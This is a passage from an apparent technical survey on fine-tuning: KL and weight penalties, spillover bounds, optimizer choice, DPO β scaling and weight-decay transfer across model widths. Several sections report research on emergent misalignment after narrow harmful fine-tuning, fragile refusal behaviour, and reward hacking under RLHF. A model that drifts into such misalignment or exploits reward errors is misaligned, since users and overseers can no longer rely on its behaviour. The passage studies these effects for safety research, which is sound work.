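In the news-story experiment, the same KL penalty protected some models much better than others, even though the distance it uses is invariant. All the models had β = 0.1, and the two Qwen 2.5 models also had the same learning rate. The penalty prevented 92% of the decline in mathematics for the three-billion-parameter model but only 12% for the seven-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse at mathematics with the penalty than without it.

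Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found almost the same trade-off in every case except Llama models trained on instructions. Luo and colleagues found that a penalty on current-task prompts reduced learning at all three model sizes they tried and did not reliably improve final accuracy.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) is more encouraging. With LoRA, a penalty of β = 0.001 greatly reduced forgetting and slightly improved learning of the new task. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in substitutes for the model's earlier training data, cut forgetting more than sevenfold without impairing new learning. This fits Luo and colleagues' view that protection depends on covering the old behaviour.

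### Why small weight changes can have wide effects

KL divergence predicts forgetting imperfectly, but keeping the weights close to their old values instead is not enough to prevent "spillover", as Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. Spillover is their term for changes in a model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

A model with two weights, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose we fine-tune it on the single input (1, 0) to raise its output there by 1. The gradient points along θ₁, so gradient descent raises θ₁ by 1 and leaves θ₂ unchanged. The output for another input, (0.6, 0.8), then rises by 0.6, although the training data doesn't include that input.

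| Change in weights | Squared weight distance | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0), with a weight penalty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.56 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty on weight distance halves the spillover here only because it halves what the model learns. The change in the last row fits the new example perfectly without changing the other output. But it is further from the original weights than the change that causes spillover, so an ordinary weight penalty would favour the harmful change.

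The theorem extends this to nonlinear networks fine-tuned on a few examples. If r is the size of the change that the examples demand, then

spillover ≥ constant · (γ·r/σ)².

Here σ is the most that a step of length 1 in the weights can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The overlap, γ, is the least that a step of length 1 can change the outputs on the other inputs, if the step is in a direction in which the fine-tuning examples can push the weights. In the example, σ is 1 and γ is 0.6.

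The proof first shows that the weights must move at least r/(2σ) to fit the new examples. It then shows that nearly all of this movement stays in the directions available at the start, and that each unit of it changes the other outputs by about γ or more. The argument relies on the weights staying close to their starting point, which seems safe but prevents them from moving in a less harmful direction.

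The bound applies to squared loss and gradient descent, and requires the network to be almost linear over the distance it moves. It also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction the examples allow. If a second example allowed movement along (0.8, −0.6), which has no effect at (0.6, 0.8), γ would fall to zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

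Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with a linear model and a small network containing one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two groups of inputs, then changed the targets for a few examples from one group. They controlled the overlap between the groups by varying how many underlying directions the groups shared. With 32 examples, the average squared change on the other group rose with overlap. In the linear model, it rose from 0.003 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all of them shared, and in the attention model, from 0.006 to 0.149. A penalty on squared weight distance reduced movement substantially, but large overlap still produced large changes on the other group.

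They also found more spillover when the second group lay further from the fine-tuning examples, and concluded that distance between inputs can't explain the spillover. But they created that distance by making the inputs larger, and in a linear model larger inputs automatically produce larger changes in output. The experiment with shared directions is more convincing.

Some evidence from real language models matches this. Lin and colleagues added a penalty on squared weight distance while training three models on medical calculations at their low learning rate. On average, the penalty raised general ability by only half a percentage point and lowered performance on the new task by nearly three points.

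The theorem counts against ordinary weight distance, but it supports the reasoning behind the Fisher metric. If the outputs are the means of normal distributions with standard deviation 1, then spillover, as Awasthi and colleagues define it, is exactly the KL divergence on the other inputs, and the matrix that determines γ is the Fisher matrix for those inputs. A Fisher penalty computed at (0.6, 0.8) would be zero for the harmless change in the last row of the table, but a developer would still need to know which inputs to protect.

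### Abilities and safe behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues used six language benchmarks that test common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, but not whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety tests, but calculated their correlation using an average over safety and ordinary tasks. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that spillover might explain emergent misalignment, but say this needs testing on real language models.

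A distance could easily predict loss of ability well and still be a poor guide to loss of safety. KL divergence measures how much behaviour changes, not whether it gets better or worse. Large changes to a skilled model usually make it worse, but a change in how often it refuses harmful requests can make it safer or less safe. If a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time, raising that rate to 98% gives a forward KL of 0.084 nats, and lowering it to 73.5% gives 0.085.

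Safe behaviour may also be more fragile. The news-story study found that fine-tuning did the most damage to abilities that models had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. In four models, the correlation across benchmarks between the gain after pretraining and the loss during fine-tuning ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. Models largely learn to refuse at the same late stage, so refusals might be among the first behaviours lost, but the study did not test them.

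The direct evidence on safety, from work described earlier, is mixed. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty sharply reduced emergent misalignment. But the approximate Fisher distances that Springer and colleagues calculated on safety data did not reliably identify which models had become harmful.

### The experiment that would decide it

To test this decisively, researchers would fine-tune models of several sizes from at least two families, on both harmless and harmful data, using supervised and reinforcement learning. For each trained model, they would measure the forward KL and the Fisher distance on new-task prompts and on a separate set of old and safety-related prompts. They would also measure the squared weight distance. Computing the full Fisher distance is feasible because it doesn't require storing the matrix F. Since F is the average of s·sᵀ, δᵀFδ is the average of (s·δ)²,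 which takes one number per sampled answer.

The researchers would then use small models to fit the relationship between each distance and the damage, and use that fit to predict the damage in larger models, separately for abilities and refusals. If KL on the old prompts predicted the damage well but the Fisher distance on the same prompts did not, the error would come from the quadratic approximation. If both predicted it well but KL on new prompts did not, the choice of prompts would matter more than the choice of metric.

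Finally, they would train new models to the same score on the new task, holding one distance at a time at a low or high value. If a distance controls how much damage fine-tuning does, lowering it should reduce that damage in models of every size, by about the amount predicted from the small models.

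## Does the optimizer bring back the dependence that the penalty removed?

With an invariant penalty, which models are best for a given β does not depend on the parameterization. But training may stop before reaching a best model, or several models may tie for best, and the outcome then depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers work directly on the weights, so training the same initial model under two parameterizations can follow different paths and produce different models, even with the same β and KL penalty.

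### One step from two encodings

The weights of the neuron from the first section can be stored as either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). As before, its output f at x = 1 is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the KL divergence from the reference output of 1 is ½(f − 1)². If the task loss is ½(f − 2)² and β is 1, the task loss plus the penalty is lowest at f = 1.5 in either encoding.

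Training starts at the reference model, where the penalty's gradient is zero. The derivative of the task loss with respect to f is −1, and the derivatives of f with respect to u and v are v and u. The first step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves (u, v) to (u + ηv, v + ηu). The table uses η = 0.01.

| Start | After one step | Output | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
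| (10, 0.1) | (10.001, 0.2) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

A step moves the output by about η(u² + v²), which is 50 times as far in the second encoding as in the first. In the second encoding, this step overshoots the best output, and the next one returns the output to about 1. Adam, whose step size is nearly fixed, gives outputs of 1.02 and 1.10 in the two encodings. The gap is smaller, but the change in output still depends on the encoding.

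With a small enough learning rate, both neurons eventually settle at 1.5. But longer training doesn't remove the dependence on parameterization when several models tie for best. For example, a model with two such neurons and separate inputs computes f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where each a is the product of one neuron's weights and starts at 1. We train it only on the input (1, 1), with a target of 4 and a KL penalty with β = 1 on that same input. The best output is 3, so any a₁ and a₂ that add up to 3 are equally good.

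If both neurons start at (1, 1), gradient descent with tiny steps ends with a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. If the first neuron starts at (10, 0.1) instead, it learns about 50 times faster than the second, and training ends with a₁ = 1.98 and a₂ = 1.02. The KL divergence on the training input is 0.5 nats in both cases. On the input (1, 0), it is 0.125 nats in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Further training won't remove this difference, but a penalty that also covered the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would leave only one best solution.

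### Natural gradient

Many optimizers take the step that most improves a linear approximation of the objective, within a limit on some distance. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses this description to compare Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all directions.

| Optimizer | What limits the step |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Ordinary weight distance |
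| Adam (approximately) | Largest change in any one weight |
| Muon | Most that the change can stretch any input |
| Natural gradient | Fisher distance |

An optimizer therefore has a distance of its own, and for the first three that distance depends on the encoding. Natural gradient replaces the gradient g with F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher matrix. In new coordinates, with J the matrix of derivatives as before, g becomes J⁻ᵀg and F⁻¹ becomes JF⁻¹Jᵀ. The step becomes

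JF⁻¹Jᵀ · J⁻ᵀg = J · F⁻¹g,

which is how any small weight change converts. Two equivalent networks should therefore still be equivalent after the step.

Natural gradient updates are invariant to parameterization only to first order, according to *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018). *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) explains that they use straight steps to approximate an ideal continuous path that is the same in all coordinates. A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in another. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that the steps still lead to the same model if the change of coordinates is affine, meaning a linear change plus a shift. Otherwise, finite steps generally lead to different models, and *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*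 (2022) notes that this happens even without surplus weights.

The single neuron's Fisher matrix F has no inverse, so we use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions that don't affect the output. A natural gradient step meant to raise the output from 1 to 2 raises it to 2.25 when it starts at (1, 1), an error of 0.25, but to 2.0001 when it starts at (10, 0.1). A step a tenth as long, meant to reach 1.1, reaches 1.1025 and 1.1000. Most practical versions damp F, which makes even short steps depend on the encoding. With damping of 1, a short step makes 67% of the intended change from (1, 1) and 99% from (10, 0.1).

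### Trust regions and clipping

Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, also uses KL divergence to set the length of each step. It maximizes gᵀδ, the expected gain from a weight change δ, subject to ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε. The solution is

δ = √( 2ε / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) · F⁻¹g,

a natural gradient step scaled to cost ε nats. The limit applies to the distance from the model just before the update, not from the reference model. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction could add up to 100 nats. TRPO makes the path less dependent on the encoding, but it doesn't replace a penalty.

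*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes TRPO as needing too much computation for large models. PPO, its successor, approximates TRPO's limit by clipping. Once the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. An ordinary optimizer, usually Adam, then updates the weights.

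Clipping is a rough substitute for a limit on distance. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that whether an update is clipped depends mainly on how likely the sampled token was. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 gives a new-to-old ratio of 2 and triggers clipping, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a ratio of only 1.125 and does not, although it moves a thousand times more probability. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that clipping does not keep KL divergence within a bound. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a projection that brings the new token probabilities back within a limit. This gives better control over the outputs, but different encodings can still lead to different models that meet the same limit.

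### Rewriting a model before fine-tuning

If the encoding affects the path of training, a developer can choose a better encoding before training begins. *SIB* (2026) does this for language models with Scale Invariant Balancing, which uses the symmetries of the weights to make the loss flatter, meaning that it rises less when the weights change. The rewritten model computes the same function as the original, so any difference after fine-tuning must come from the path.

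The balancing rewrite improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting when ordinary fine-tuning gradually trades old abilities for new ones, but it makes little difference when ordinary fine-tuning already causes no forgetting. *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which studies the same method, describes this second regime as a cliff, where training recipes switch abruptly from learning without forgetting to catastrophic forgetting with no extra learning. Established methods for preventing forgetting do little to help there.

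*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (Hou, Graham and Yurtsever, 2026) rebalances the weights throughout training instead. It places a diagonal matrix D between two weight matrices U and V that the network multiplies together. After each optimizer step, it rescales every column of U and row of V to a fixed length and moves the leftover scale into D. The neuron's two encodings would both become u = 1, v = 1 and D = 1, so they would take the same next step. The rescaling leaves the network's function exactly unchanged for attention and ReLU layers, but not for layers with some other common activation functions.

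Hou and colleagues chose one learning-rate constant on small image classifiers and reused it for language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The results were competitive with ordinary training tuned separately for each model. These runs started from random weights and had no reference model, so they did not test whether penalty coefficients also transfer.

A penalty can also target flatness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* penalizes the squared length of the objective's gradient, on the theory that a model exploiting errors in the reward often sits on a sharp peak. This worked better than a KL penalty for human-preference rewards and for mathematics, including when another model graded the answers. But the penalty depends on the encoding. If the objective changes at a rate of 1 with the neuron's output, the squared gradient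 is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the same coefficient penalizes the second encoding about 50 times as much.

### Emergent misalignment and the choice of optimizer

The clearest evidence that the optimizer affects alignment comes from a 2026 study by Jason (no surname given), Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on narrow harmful data and measured the resulting emergent misalignment. Their main experiment covered all 128 combinations of four Qwen3 sizes, four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes. They also compared 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters.

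Above one billion parameters, misalignment rates were similar across models, with no consistent effect of size or family, but they varied sevenfold across optimizers. Muon preserved alignment best, and Lion, which uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, did worst. The optimizers still differed substantially when Jason and colleagues compared models at the same training loss, so Muon's advantage was not just a result of learning less. They caution that the standard test for emergent misalignment has known flaws, which might hide an effect of size. Kaczér and colleagues did find more misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one, but their comparison used single runs.

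How the weight change is distributed across directions explains part of the spread. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Two updates with singular values of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same squared weight distance, 1, but the first puts everything into one direction. Adam and Lion concentrated their updates in a few directions, while Muon distributed them almost evenly.

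To test whether this concentration causes misalignment, the researchers added a spectral penalty that favours more even singular values. The penalty restored much of the lost alignment for Adam and Lion, with almost no increase in training loss. For Adam on insecure code, it eliminated emergent misalignment.

The penalty worked better with some optimizers than with others. Even with the penalty, Lion remained far more misaligned than Muon, so concentration can't be the whole cause. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had the most concentrated updates, yet the penalty made its alignment worse. SGD is hard to compare with the other optimizers because its runs ended with much higher training losses and better alignment than theirs, which suggests they had learned less of the harmful data.

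The spectral penalty is also only partly invariant. The singular values of a LoRA update BA do not depend on how the update is factored into B and A, but rescaling some hidden units relative to others can change them.

### Which optimizer forgets less

Liu and colleagues found that a model forgets least when developers fine-tune it with the optimizer used in pretraining. They pretrained GPT-2 small models with either AdamW (Adam with weight decay) or Muon, then fine-tuned each model with both. The matching optimizer gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on mathematics, instructions and code. Their explanation is that each optimizer leaves a characteristic pattern in the model's activations, and updates from the same optimizer disturb that pattern less.

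Other experiments support this for models pretrained with AdamW. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one such model and 2.1 times as much in another, at equal fine-tuning loss. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found more forgetting with Muon in Llama 2-7B, but the difference nearly disappeared with LoRA at moderate ranks.

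The rule is much weaker for models pretrained with Muon. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch. The table shows how much the loss on pretraining data rose after fine-tuning at one learning rate.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning with AdamW | Fine-tuning with Muon |
|---|---|---|
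| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Muon | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Switching optimizers increased forgetting by half in the model pretrained with AdamW but made no real difference in the other model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry from about 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

They also found that tests on small models can favor the wrong pretraining optimizer for large ones. With little pretraining data, models pretrained with Muon had the better trade-off after fine-tuning, but with enough data, models pretrained with AdamW did. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW moved ahead at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for a 30-million-parameter model but at only 10 for a 600-million-parameter one. At 40 tokens per parameter, a developer who tested the small model would therefore choose Muon, although AdamW was better for the larger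 one.

Li and colleagues trace this reversal to the gap between the correct token's logit and the average wrong logit, divided by the spread of the wrong logits. When this ratio is high, random changes to the logits are less likely to make a correct answer wrong. If Li and colleagues are right, the same KL budget could damage one pretrained model more than another.

Muon's results on forgetting seem to conflict with its results on emergent misalignment, since the Qwen3 models were also pretrained with AdamW. But the misalignment study used LoRA, which narrows the gap in forgetting. Losing general knowledge is also a different kind of damage from adopting harmful behaviour, so an optimizer chosen to prevent one may not prevent the other.

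### When a smaller β keeps the model closer

In DPO, the coefficient itself affects the size of the optimizer's steps. For a pair of answers, let Δ be how much fine-tuning has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss and its derivative are

L = −ln σ(βΔ), dL/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start Δ is zero, so the derivative is −β/2. Under plain SGD, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0005 makes the first step 20 times smaller. A lower β, meant to let the model move further, therefore also slows training.

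Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out the consequence by assuming that learning effectively stops once the derivative's size falls to some small value τ. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) = τ gives

Δ = ln(β/τ − 1) / β.

If β is 2τ or less, the derivative is too small from the start, so the model stays near its reference. The margin Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ and falls as β increases further. The table uses τ = 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SGD.

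| β | Size of first derivative | Predicted margin, as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |

The measurements followed this pattern. The KL divergence hardly changed at the two smallest coefficients, but it reached 0.83 nats per token at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. AdamW partly hides the effect by rescaling the gradients, but Kruzhilov still found it at very small β. It may also help explain why lowering β raised the KL divergence less than expected in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing models.

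The training loss doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Two runs, one with half the β and twice the learning rate of the other, had almost identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed about threefold and their win rates on a standard test differed by 14 percentage points.

Dividing the loss by β fixes this. The best model stays the same, but the derivative becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β. Under SGD, multiplying the original learning rate by β reproduces the original training run. The division lets a developer change β without also changing the speed of training, though it doesn't make DPO better than a well-tuned original.

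### Longer training and a fixed KL target

Much of this dependence might disappear if developers trained for long enough or compared models at the same KL divergence. For DPO, longer training helps when annotators disagree. If 90% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when the margin Δ satisfies βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2. That margin is 22 for β = 0.1 and 220 for β = 0.01, so a smaller β allows a larger change. But if each pair has only one label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

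Models with the same training loss can still differ. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models until they overfitted. At any given training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the originals.

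Lengthening a step increases this rotation roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length α lowers the loss by 2α − α² and causes α units of rotation. Each unit of loss reduction then comes with 0.53 units of rotation when α is 0.1, but 1 unit when α is 1. In toy networks built from products of weights, like the two neurons above, large steps erased pretrained features even though all the networks fitted the new task almost perfectly.

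Rofin and colleagues argue that models with the same training loss have moved equally far with respect to the task. Those models may still differ in KL divergence, so the result counts more against relying on long training than against using a fixed KL target. The result also may not extend to alignment, since Jason and colleagues found that the learning rate affected misalignment only through the final training loss.

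The best support for a fixed KL target comes from reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train four models on mathematics with AdamW and Muon, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 for both. At the same learning rate, AdamW moved the models further from their starting point, so the coefficient alone did not determine the distance. When the learning rate was tuned for each optimizer, accuracy was similar, and in all four models the optimizer with the lower forward KL preserved more of the model's other abilities on average. In Qwen3-1.7B, Muon's overall weight change was almost four times as large as AdamW's, yet this did not lead to systematically more forgetting.

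This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' view that forgetting depends on the KL shift and not on the training algorithm itself. However, at a given KL divergence, the 1.2-billion-parameter models forgot slightly less of their pretraining data when the optimizer matched the one from pretraining. In the Qwen3 models, KL divergence did not consistently predict the rise in loss on general text and chat. The differences in forgetting between optimizers were also mostly small enough to be noise.

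A KL target, such as one enforced by an adaptive controller, can therefore correct for an optimizer that moves a model too far overall. But as the two-neuron example shows, it can't control which behaviour changes on prompts where KL isn't measured. For emergent misalignment, the most important experiment would compare Muon and Lion at the same KL divergence on a broad set of prompts, because a large gap in alignment remained when their training losses were matched.

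## Does width theory cover penalties and fine-tuning?

An alignment penalty differs in two ways from the hyperparameters that μP transfers well across model widths. It is a regularizer, and developers apply it when they fine-tune a pretrained model, not when they train one from random weights. *Tensor Programs V* excludes regularizers and warns about fine-tuning. Later research has extended width theory to weight decay, the weight penalty whose transfer researchers have tested most, and to fine-tuning learning rates.

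### Why μP leaves out regularization

*Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) among the settings that do not transfer. Their main purpose is regularization, which in that paper means preventing overfitting. Larger models need more regularization, as do models trained on less data. μP's rules depend on width but not on the amount of data, so they cannot adjust regularization for dataset size.

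A model with a single weight shows how much the data can matter. Suppose the right value of the weight differs from its reference value θ₀ by an amount that varies between tasks with variance 1. Each of N training examples gives a noisy measurement of the right value, with variance 100. Training minimizes

average of ½·(measurement − θ)² + (λ/2)·(θ − θ₀)²,

which moves θ a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way from θ₀ to the average measurement. That average has a noise variance of 100/N, and the fraction with the smallest expected error is 1/(1 + 100/N). The best λ is therefore 100/N, or 1 for 100 examples and 0.1 for 1,000. Width plays no part in the calculation.

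The warning about fine-tuning arises because the researchers judged transfer by which settings gave the lowest training loss. Overfitting was not the main limit in their pretraining runs, so those settings also did well on new data. On a small fine-tuning dataset, however, a model can reach a very low training loss by memorizing the examples. After pretraining BERT-large with transferred settings, the researchers chose its fine-tuning settings by hand on the full-sized model rather than relying on μP.

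They also describe regularization as a matter of degree, because the learning rate and batch size can reduce overfitting too. Weight decay is less of a pure regularizer than they assumed.

### Weight decay as a moving average

AdamW, in PyTorch's version, changes each weight w at every step to

(1 − ηλ)·w − η·u,

where u is Adam's normalized gradient, usually no larger than about 1. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, point out that this is a moving average. With τ = 1/(ηλ), the new weight is

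(1 − 1/τ)·w + (1/τ)·(−u/λ).

An update from k steps ago is scaled by about e^(−k/τ), so the current weights are mostly an average of the last τ updates. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, τ is 10,000 steps.

When a model becomes four times wider, μP divides the learning rate of its hidden weights by four. If λ stays at 0.1, the timescale rises to 40,000 steps. After 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate, 61% of the starting weights would remain in the average, compared with 14% in the narrower model. Restoring the timescale to 10,000 steps requires raising λ to 0.4, and in general λ must grow in proportion to width to keep the timescale constant.

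Wang and Aitchison propose keeping the timescale fixed in epochs (passes through the dataset). Ten times as much data means ten times as many steps per epoch, so λ should fall tenfold if the learning rate stays fixed. They tested this on image classifiers trained on 80,000 to 1.28 million small images, and on a 124-million-parameter language model trained on a quarter, a half and all of a collection of web text. As the data grew, the best λ fell sharply but the best timescale in epochs hardly changed.

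The width experiments covered image classifiers over a fourfold range of widths and small GPT models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. The best λ rose roughly in proportion to width. With λ fixed, the best μP learning rate for an image classifier shifted greatly between widths, but it became much more stable when λ grew with width. The language model results come from one run per setting.

### How weight decay overrides μP

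In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) find the moving-average picture useful but incomplete, because each update depends on the ones before it. If updates didn't depend on earlier ones, a single well-chosen average over the data could replace training. To explain why the timescale should stay fixed, they look instead at relative updates, the size of a step as a fraction of the size of the current weights.

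Weight decay brings the weights to a size where growth and shrinkage balance. If each step moves a weight by about η in a direction unrelated to its current value, the step adds η² to the average squared weight w², and decay removes about 2ηλw². These balance at w² = η/(2λ), which makes the relative step

η/w = √(2ηλ).

Once the weights have settled, only the product ηλ matters.

μP prescribes something different. In a hidden layer, the starting weights are about 1/√n and each step is about 1/n, so relative steps should be half as large in a model four times wider. If λ grows in proportion to width, ηλ stays constant. The wider model's relative steps then start out half as large but end up equal to the narrower model's. Weight decay has cancelled μP's scaling.

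Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with up to about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well across widths when they held ηλ constant and poorly when they held λ constant. In theory, holding ηλ constant should have spoiled the transfer.

They trace the discrepancy to an assumption in μP. A layer's output changes most when the weight update lines up with the layer's inputs. μP assumes that updates line up with the inputs about √n times better than the weights themselves do, which is true when the weights are still random at the start of training. But this ratio quickly fell to about 1 during training at every width they compared. The same relative change in the weights then produces the same relative change in output at any width, so wider models no longer need smaller relative steps.

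One cause is batch size. Each update in these runs combined about a million tokens, while a layer had at most a few thousand inputs, so other tokens' contributions far outweighed each token's own. The other cause is that after enough training the weights consist mostly of past updates, which line up with the inputs about as well as the next update will.

μP's remaining effect is a kind of warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. At 16 times the base width, relative steps begin 16 times smaller than they would without μP's scaling, then catch up. In the LLaMA runs, an extra exponential warm-up could largely replace μP, though it was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Extending the usual linear warm-up to half the run did not work as well.

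### A square-root rule

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, keep μP's learning rates but argue for increasing λ more slowly. They aim to hold each layer's gain (the size of its output relative to its input) constant. Normalization layers cancel differences in gain before they reach later layers, but the differences still affect the gradients, where they act like differences in learning rate.

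In LLaMA-style models, the largest singular values of the weight matrices grew as √(η/λ)·n^0.75. With η proportional to 1/n, keeping these values constant requires λ to grow as √n. The rule applies to the large matrices, while embeddings and other parameters whose number grows only in proportion to n get no weight decay. With these settings, the best learning rate and λ carried over from a width of 256 to 2,048, or from about 19 million to 500 million parameters. A two-layer network trained on random numbers needed the same scaling, which suggests the rule comes from the architecture and not from language data.

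The exponent of 0.75 lies halfway between two simpler cases. If trained weights were unrelated to the layer's inputs, the gain would grow as √n for weights of a given size, and λ could stay fixed. If the weights aligned completely with the inputs, the gain would grow as n, and λ would have to grow as n too. Wang and Aitchison assume complete alignment in arguing that their rule keeps outputs at the right size.

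The table compares the three rules for a fourfold widening, using the formulas above.

| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096, λ fixed | Width 4,096, λ grows as √n | Width 4,096, λ grows as n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Timescale in steps | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Relative step after settling | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
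| Typical weight after settling | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

The experiments may be too coarse to show whether the square-root or the linear rule is right. Over a fourfold range of widths, the two rules differ by a factor of two, the same as the spacing between the values of λ that Wang and Aitchison tried on their GPT models. Fan and colleagues found that a wide range of λ values worked almost equally well when a higher λ was paired with a lower learning rate, so the exact λ may matter little if the learning rate suits it. Fan and colleagues caution that the exponent could differ in other architectures.

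### Depth, batch size, training length and grouped-query attention

In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) use the linear rule for hidden and output weights and do not correct λ for depth. If the batch becomes κ times larger, they multiply both η and λ by √κ. If the model trains on κ times as many tokens with the same batch size, they divide both by √κ. Both adjustments keep the timescale 1/(ηλ) at the same fraction of the run.

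Wang and Aitchison also keep that fraction fixed, but they change only λ. For four times as much data, they would divide λ by four, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues would halve both λ and η. Both rules include the amount of data, which *Tensor Programs V* had identified as missing from μP.

In their largest test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate learning rates, weight decay and other settings for each type of module in a 50-million-parameter model. With the best uniform settings, that model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they reused the separate settings on a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.32.

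*GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the rules to grouped-query attention, a design common in current language models in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. If r query heads share a set, the learning rate η for key and value weights rises by a factor of (1 + √r)/2 and λ falls by the same factor, so ηλ again stays constant. For r = 4, the factor is 1.5.

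In tests on models with 26 to 177 million parameters, the best λ (converted to the base width) and the best timescale in epochs both transferred, though the timescale transferred slightly better. Chickering and colleagues note that this result was not guaranteed, since they trained the larger models for a different number of steps. Learning-rate transfer became noisier as more query heads shared each set of keys and values, and they suggest avoiding this design when transfer is critical.

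### Two conventions for λ

Some of the disagreement about weight decay is only about notation. In PyTorch, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. In the paper that introduced AdamW, the factor is 1 − λ. With η = 0.001, a λ of 0.1 in PyTorch's convention equals 0.0001 in the original one. The table gives each rule in both conventions.

| Change to the model or training run | λ, PyTorch's convention | λ, original convention |
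|---|---|---|
| Four times the width, linear rule | × 4 | unchanged |
| Four times the width, square-root rule | × 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Twice the batch size | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Four times the data, η unchanged | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 |
| Four times the data, η halved | ÷ 2 | ÷ 4 |

The two rules for data agree in the original convention. The two rules for width disagree in both, so that dispute is real.

*Tensor Programs V* advises keeping AdamW's weight decay the same at every width, but doesn't specify which AdamW convention it means. Under the original convention, this advice is the linear rule. Under PyTorch's, it means keeping λ fixed, which led to poor transfer in experiments by Wang and Aitchison and by Kosson and colleagues.

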